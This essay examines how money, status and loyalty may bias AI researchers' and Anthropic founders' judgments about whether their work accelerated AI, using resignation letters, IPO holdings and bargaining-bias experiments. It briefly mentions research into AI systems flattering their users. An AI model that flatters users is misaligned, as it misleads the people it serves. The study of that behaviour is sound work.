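Researchers can leave with a warning without regretting their work. Mrinank Sharma, who joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. Landymore reports in *Doom and Gloom* that Sharma studied why AI systems flatter their users, developed defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and wrote one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). According to Global News, Sharma said he had achieved all he had hoped for at the company and was proud of his efforts, but feared for a world "in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one.

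His letter also contains some self-criticism. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both "within myself" and in the organization, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no example, so we can't tell whether he meant the pace of AI. Days later, he published a note, *Why I Left Anthropic*, saying that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to be interested.

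The most detailed defense of past work also comes from someone who had left. Two years after leaving OpenAI, Paul Christiano wrote that he stood behind his research on RLHF. He had no job there to protect, yet he estimated that the harm was very low. He also admitted a specific mistake and gave figures that others could dispute. None of the people who left Anthropic in 2026 did as much in these statements.

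Jack Clark and Dario Amodei are also former OpenAI employees. When Clark wrote that GPT-2 had helped to industrialize AI, he was judging his work for a previous employer, and he was more specific about his mistakes than Zarkesh. But both men now run a company that grew out of that work, and they have a lot to lose if people conclude that it was wrong. Having left a company matters less than whether a person's current job still depends on the old work having been right.

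### What can we learn by comparing them with current staff?

Current and former employees agree surprisingly closely about the danger. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

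Some people who have stayed also have doubts about speed. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote hours before Coxon resigned that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

Researchers can say that AI is dangerous or that companies are racing without leaving their jobs. Those who stay and those who leave disagree about whether it helps to take part. Hubinger was Benton's manager, and both are very worried about human extinction, so that worry can't explain why Hubinger stayed at Anthropic while Benton left to evaluate AI companies from outside.

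People who join and people who resign may also disagree less than their choices suggest. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025, he thought the company probably did more good than harm but wished he were surer. When Zarkesh left, he was no longer confident that it did. If one person puts the chance that Anthropic is good for the world at 55% and another at 45%, they hardly disagree, but the first may join and the second resign.

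People who leave a company often had doubts about it already, so their doubts don't show that people see more clearly once they stop being paid. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 doubt that it does good. In one year, 30 of the doubters leave, along with 45 of the other 900. Doubters then make up 40% of the people who left and under 8% of those who stayed, even though leaving has not changed anyone's mind.

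Public statements exaggerate the difference further. If half of the 30 doubters who left publish a letter, but only 3 of the 45 other people who left do, 15 of the 18 letters will be critical. These numbers are invented, but the effect is probably real, because people who leave contented have little reason to write an open letter.

The same sorting affects who stays. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said he would have quit Anthropic years ago if he had agreed with Ellen. His staying shows that he wasn't persuaded, but not that he is right or that his job made him hard to persuade. At a more cautious company, the people who leave may be those who want to move faster. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer left Google because it would not release their chatbot. Someone who listened only to people leaving Google in 2021 might have concluded that the industry was moving too slowly.

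Zarkesh's account is more informative than a simple comparison because he describes how his own mind changed. Some of his doubts came before he left, so leaving can't have caused them. But he wrote that his perspective shifted a great deal afterwards, over three months and hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists. These conversations gave him information he had lacked at Anthropic, but some of the people he spoke to may have welcomed criticism of a competitor or wanted a good story. During the same months, OpenAI published its perplexity figures and Amodei called for a slower pace, so Zarkesh might have changed his mind even if he had stayed.

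Leaving can also create new reasons to hold a view. Benton's argument for independent evaluation supports the work of his new employer, METR, although he presumably went there because he already believed in independent evaluation. Someone who has become known for a warning may also find it hard to take back. Coxon's thread had 169 million views within days, according to paddo, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. By November Coxon was arguing at Stanford for slower AI development, as Grayson (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*.

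Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and that would probably hurt their value. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said about the danger, but much weaker evidence about whether he was right or how much his own research had contributed.

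People who gave up something to stay silent are harder to find, as are those who left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as illness or a partner's job. The second group would make a much better comparison because they did not leave over their doubts. Private notes written before a resignation would also help, since they could show which opinions predated it.

Part of Zarkesh's explanation can also be tested without anyone resigning. According to IT之家, he urged his former colleagues to talk to more people elsewhere in the industry. If many of them did so and came to share his doubts while keeping their jobs and stock, their earlier confidence probably came more from isolation than from money.

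## How might money, status and loyalty shape these judgments?

Most people who have said whether they sped up AI stand to gain or lose from the answer. Anthropic's founders have by far the most money at stake. Critics, funders and former colleagues also have reputations and friendships to protect, which can bias their estimates of the speedup upward as easily as downward.

### What the founders own

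Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. By December 3 the price had reached $119.90, which made the company worth $1.57 trillion, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026). Each of the seven founders owns between 237 and 241 million shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026). At the December 3 price, those shares are worth about $28 billion per founder and $200 billion in total. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering.

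The value of the founders' shares changes quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the share price rose from roughly $82 to more than $110 in the week before December 1, which added more than $6 billion to each founder's holdings. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* that Amodei's pay for 2025 was $18 million, mostly in stock. A 1% change in the share price now changes the value of his holdings by almost 16 times his 2025 pay.

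Employees have a lot at stake too. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, put the staff's total gain from the offering at $430 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that Anthropic's filing does not disclose the stake of Benjamin Mann, who is also part of this history. The filing does not count him among the co-founders, although people often call him one.

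The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. But the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and not legally binding, and a founder who honors the pledge would still have more than $5 billion. Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, about 2% of the shares listed under his name, into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them.

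The founders could lose power as well as money. Together they control 50.1% of the shareholder votes, which gives them a say in how one of the leading AI companies develops the technology. Someone who believes they will use that power well, or that their donations will save lives, has an unselfish reason to want the company to succeed, and a pledge to donate doesn't weaken that reason.

### What each speaker had at stake

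Some of these people's stakes were worth much less when they spoke. Anthropic did not exist in 2019, when Amodei told Karen Hao why he wanted a bigger language model. In March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group had been among the first to recognize scaling, investors valued the company at $61.5 billion. A 1.4% stake, roughly what each founder has now, would have been worth about $900 million. By February 2026, when he estimated that holding back Claude had gained the world a few months, the same percentage was worth $5.3 billion.

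Paul Christiano published his defense of RLHF two years after leaving OpenAI, while he was running a small nonprofit. In 2023 he became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. He was already a trustee when he talked to Dwarkesh Patel that October. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so he did not stand to profit from its success, but he had agreed to help oversee a company founded by several of his co-authors.

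Nearly everyone had reasons to make the effect seem larger as well as reasons to make it seem smaller:

| Speaker | Reasons to play down the speed-up | Reasons to play it up |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | His reputation as a safety researcher; loyalty to co-authors | Credit for an important method |
| Clark, 2024 | The reputation of a company he co-founded | Credit for GPT-2 |
| Amodei, 2025–26 | Blame, and the risk of stricter rules for his company | Credit for scaling, which helps to attract investors and staff |
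| Tallinn, 2025 | His reputation as a funder of AI safety; his investment in Anthropic | Few |
| Ellen, 2025 | Few | His case against Anthropic depends on a large speed-up |

A founder gains most by claiming credit for discovering scaling while denying blame for what followed. Amodei made something like the first claim in 2024, when he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, "although I invented AI scaling, I don't know that much about that either" (quoted in *Two Anthropics*). He was modestly answering a question about the future, but he also claimed sole credit for work that OpenAI's own papers attribute to many people.

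But Amodei doesn't always choose what looks most profitable. *Two Anthropics* also recounts that OpenAI's board offered to make him chief executive in November 2023, after firing Sam Altman, and that he declined. The essay treats this as evidence of his sincerity, on the grounds that he could not have given up more. He certainly gave up status at the time, though staying at Anthropic later made him one of the richest people in the world.

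Loyalty may matter more than money to people who are already rich. One online commenter argued that top executives would hardly notice losing a few million dollars, and that the hardest part would be telling close colleagues to shut down a project they had worked on for years. Anthropic's founders have unusually strong ties. Two are siblings, Jared Kaplan moved into AI partly to be with his friends, and all seven have nearly equal stakes. A founder who called GPT-3 a mistake would be judging people they have worked with for a decade.

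Critics have friends and audiences too. Someone who has spent years campaigning against AI companies would find it awkward to conclude that one of them had made little difference. Critics have much less money at stake, but an online community that rewards harsh judgments of Anthropic can influence its members as surely as a company can influence its staff.

### Experiments on self-serving judgment

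*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the best-known experiments on this kind of bias. Pairs of people read the file of a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. The experimenters randomly assigned one person in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other to be the defendant. Each person privately guessed what a judge who read the same file had awarded, and earned a bonus for being close. The two then tried to agree on a settlement, and delay cost them both money.

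In the first experiment, everyone read the same pages and had a reason to guess the judge's award accurately. People playing the plaintiff still guessed about $14,500 more than people playing the defendant. That gap was nearly half the actual award of about $30,500.

Another experiment varied when people learned their roles. When they knew before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. Each side's interests were the same in both versions, so wanting more money can't explain the difference. Babcock and Loewenstein concluded that people who know which side they are on give more weight to the facts that favor it as they read.

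These results have held up fairly well. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment on a computer network and got largely similar results. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) used a different bargaining task, in which failure to agree caused a strike that was costly for both sides. It found that the larger the two sides' biases, the longer the strikes lasted.

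Babcock and Loewenstein also looked for the bias among people with real jobs at stake. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes how they asked school board presidents and teachers' union heads across Pennsylvania to list nearby districts comparable to their own. Negotiators use such lists to argue about fair pay. The districts the union heads chose paid teachers about $700 a year more, on average, than those the board presidents chose, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more.

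### Does this apply to experts judging their own work?

Expertise does not seem to protect people from bias. In a study of 468 students from twelve American law schools, Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier findings that both lawyers and law students, though trained to argue both sides of a case, are on average overconfident and make self-serving judgments of fairness when they represent a client.

In some ways AI researchers are in a worse position than the people in the experiments, who had played their roles for less than an hour and stood to gain a few dollars. Researchers who helped build GPT-3 have spent years with the people and beliefs that led to it. They also can't read the evidence before learning their role, because they built GPT-3 before there was any evidence about its effects. And the experimenters could reveal the correct answer to the guesses about the lawsuit, but nobody will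 ever find out when powerful AI would have arrived without OpenAI.

These results may not fully apply to researchers' accounts of their own work. The participants were in a dispute over money, whereas a researcher writing about his past may mainly want to understand it. Unlike the students, scientists publish for readers who will look for mistakes. And because the experiments measure averages across many people, we can't use them to determine whether Christiano in particular was biased, or by how much.

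In the first experiment, the plaintiffs' average guess was about 1.6 times the defendants'. Published estimates of how much safety researchers sped up AI differ by a factor of several hundred. If the bias among researchers is roughly as large as in the lawsuit, it explains little of that range, most of which comes from people estimating different things. It could explain a larger part of the gap between Christiano and Oliver Habryka, whose estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of about five. But there is little reason to assume that the bias stays the same size when the question has no known answer.

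### Disclosure and the OpenAI grant

People with a conflict of interest usually disclose it. A 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore shows why this may not be enough. People estimated the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly from a distance, after getting a suggestion from an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested an average of about $16. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested an average of about $20 if they kept this secret, and about $24 if they had to disclose it, perhaps because they expected the other person to discount the advice, or felt that a warning made exaggeration fair.

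The people making the estimates knew which way the advice was biased, but not by how much. They discounted it too little and ended up with higher estimates than when the conflict of interest was secret.

Open Philanthropy thoroughly disclosed its ties to OpenAI when it announced a $30 million grant to the lab in 2017. It said that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, its executive director. It added that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, rather than from the money.

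Anyone reading this in 2017 could see that the people involved were close, but it was much harder to tell what a foundation without those ties would have done. It might have refused, or it might have made the same grant, since few people who worried about advanced AI had a chance to join the board of a company building it. The friendships could also have helped by giving Karnofsky a better idea of what OpenAI's researchers intended.

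Karnofsky left the board in 2021, when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was starting Anthropic. He later joined the company. Lichtenberg notes that Daniela Amodei's holdings include about 264,500 stock options and share awards that belong to Karnofsky, worth at most about $32 million at the December price.

A detailed public reassessment of the grant by Karnofsky or Open Philanthropy is hard to find. It would be valuable because they made their aim clear enough to check. They could say which decisions the board seat influenced and whether OpenAI would have made them anyway. But readers would have trouble interpreting it, because Karnofsky would be defending his own judgment if he stood by the grant and criticizing his wife's main competitor if he regretted it.

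### Tallinn invested and Dai declined

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded AI safety work for many years, was one of Anthropic's first investors. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for even longer, turned down a chance to invest. They discussed their decisions in September 2025, in reply to Remmelt Ellen's essay on Anthropic.

Tallinn wrote that people often ask him why he invests in AI if he is worried about it. He said they usually assume, wrongly, that AI would not happen nearly as fast without his money. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he gave three reasons for it:

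- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so refusing to invest changes little.
- He gives away more when he is richer.
- The world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, and that is when his investments are likely to do well.

The third reason is that Tallinn's shares work like insurance. They should pay out when AI moves fast and safety research needs money most. This reason doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is a force for good. But shares in a large chip company would also have gone up, and buying them on the stock market would not have given a new AI laboratory any cash or approval. The insurance is also less useful if money can't buy much safety research in the little time left.

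Tallinn still accepted the criticism as fair under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. One investor staying out makes no difference, but a company like Anthropic might have had a different start if every worried investor had stayed out. He also conceded that having investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped them recruit at first. He had hesitated because investing might look like approval of the company, and he had discussed that risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Looking back, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had refused, though he added that the difference might not be visible yet.

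Tallinn had cited Dai's refusal as an example of this way of reasoning, and Dai corrected him. Although Dai is known for developing a related decision theory, he said he was too confused about how to apply such theories to rely on them. He also suspected that people differ too much for one person's choice to be tied to many others'. He had refused because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of human extinction. He also wanted to avoid "becoming biased in favor of Anthropic in my thoughts and speech".

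Dai's refusal was very expensive. Anthropic's total value has risen about 25-fold since March 2025 alone, when the company was already four years old. This may bias him too, since people like to believe that a costly sacrifice was worthwhile. That bias is a smaller problem than owning the shares, because he earns nothing by criticizing Anthropic.

Tallinn accepted the part of the criticism about principle and disputed the part about consequences. If money simply determined people's opinions, we would expect him to have rejected all of it. His answer on consequences also excuses him, and the best test of it is how other companies raised money. He pointed out that several other groups that left OpenAI raised theirs from venture capitalists, which supports him on the total amount raised. It doesn't settle whether the same people would have joined a company if he hadn't been publicly associated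 with it.

He also observed that, outside AI, hardly anyone worries that a start-up might leave the world worse off. He thinks this is the main reason venture capitalists and technologists tend to dismiss the danger from AI, since their experience makes it hard to see AI as an exception. He added that doubts about whether a technology is good also make it harder to raise money. If he is right, people can reach a convenient conclusion through habits that served them well elsewhere, without twisting any evidence.

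### The safeguards people have tried

Zac Hatfield-Dodds wrote down conditions for quitting before he joined Anthropic, and added others when new issues arose. Some are "hard" lines that require him to leave if a particular event happens, and others are "soft" and depend on his judgment. He committed not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. He has not published the full list, but his examples include a severe or willful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company abolishing its Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement.

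The method resembles reading the lawsuit before learning your role, since he chose at least some of the conditions before he had colleagues and shares to protect. Its weakness is that a person who both writes the conditions and judges whether they have been met can find a reading that lets him stay. This became clear when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, and a reader asked Hatfield-Dodds why that did not count as a violation. Anthropic had followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but the reader doubted that a commitment meant much if the company could amend it as soon as it became a burden. Another reader thought the trust had formal power over the board but little real influence, in which case Anthropic would not need to abolish it. If he gave the list to someone outside the company and let that person judge, it would be harder to interpret the conditions in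 favor of staying.

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025, he had already published his main views on AI. He had also agreed with the company that he could write freely about everything except his work there, as long as he made clear he was speaking for himself. He planned to keep his expenses low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the company's shares lose their value. He also listed his disagreements with the company. In a footnote, he wrote that its researchers had "played a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities in the past", and gave Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example.

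He recognized that none of this removes the problem. Informal pressure can limit what people say even when their contract doesn't, and he already owned shares in other companies that would benefit from AI. He also refused to promise that he would never come to agree with his new colleagues, because they might be right. That is reasonable, but if his views move toward theirs, outsiders won't know whether he was persuaded by good reasons or just picked up the views of the people around him. They can at least compare his views with his earlier essays to see how far he has moved.

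Formal restrictions on criticism are easier to remove than informal ones. Anthropic used to have secret non-disparagement agreements with departing employees. Carlsmith thought this was bad, and noted that the company had stopped using them and no longer enforced old ones. While such agreements were in force, outsiders could learn very little from a former employee's silence.

Donation pledges may even spread the conflict of interest. If the founders keep their promise, they will give away about $160 billion at the December price. If even a small part of that went to AI safety, many researchers and campaigners outside Anthropic would depend on grants that grow with its share price. One newcomer to the field reported hearing a few people complain that Open Philanthropy, which funds many AI safety groups, had made it harder to campaign publicly for AI safety policies because of fears that such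 campaigns might hurt Anthropic. Although this report is hearsay, the financial incentive to avoid hurting Anthropic is clear.

The experiments suggest an easier safeguard, which is to ask people to list the weaknesses of their own case. In the experiment that tested this, 4% of the pairs who did so failed to settle, against 35% of those who did not. Telling people about self-serving bias had no effect on their guesses, because they expected the bias to affect only the other side.

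Christiano's account of his "big miscalculation" is close to such a list, and Carlsmith spends much of his essay on objections to his own decision. Jack Clark's essay on GPT-2 lists weaknesses in the team's predictions, though not in the decision to build the model. A similar list from Amodei about GPT-3 would be more useful than another general admission that Anthropic has made mistakes. Ellen, by contrast, deliberately wrote a one-sided case and left the defense to Anthropic's staff.

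Outside review helps only if the reviewers look at the disputed question. METR examined how fast Anthropic was developing AI, which is relevant to acceleration, but not how the company had affected its competitors.

### Why a motive doesn't make a claim false

A person with a motive to make a claim may still be right. Google's reluctance to release its chatbot is evidence about replaceability whether a founder of Anthropic or a critic mentions it. But a motive does affect how much we can learn from someone's claim alone.

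Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a company sped AI up a lot or only a little. Its founder would say "only a little" 95% of the time if that were true, and 90% of the time if it were false. When he says it, the chance that it is true rises from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

His denial is almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't count against him either. Now suppose he would admit to a large speed-up 10% of the time if it had happened and 5% of the time if it had not. An admission raises the chance of a large speed-up to

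0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) ≈ 67%

This is why admissions tend to be more informative than denials. But the second calculation depends on how often someone would admit to a large effect that wasn't real. The inventors of a famous technology might do so quite often, because some people would admire them for starting the AI boom. Clark's statement that the staged release of GPT-2 backfired is better evidence than his statement that GPT-2 helped to industrialize AI, because only the second flatters him. Carlsmith's remark about Amodei is also fairly strong evidence of what Carlsmith believed, since he gained nothing by making it weeks before he started work at Amodei's company.

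Readers can check many claims in this dispute without relying on the word of anyone involved. Papers list their authors, their publication dates and the sizes of their models. The founders' holdings appear in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a company can face lawsuits if such a filing is misleading. Archived copies of Anthropic's policies show what it promised and when it changed those promises. Interested parties can also correct their critics on facts like these. Ellen had written that Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX took part in Anthropic's first funding round. Tallinn noted that it did not, and that it bought $500 million of non-voting shares later.

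Outsiders could check some claims if the people who hold the evidence released it. If Amodei published "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", readers would know when he wrote it and might learn whether he had considered the danger if his hypothesis was right. Records from Google and DeepMind could show how close they were to training a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI published its results. Such records are most useful if people wrote them before they knew which answer would make them look good.
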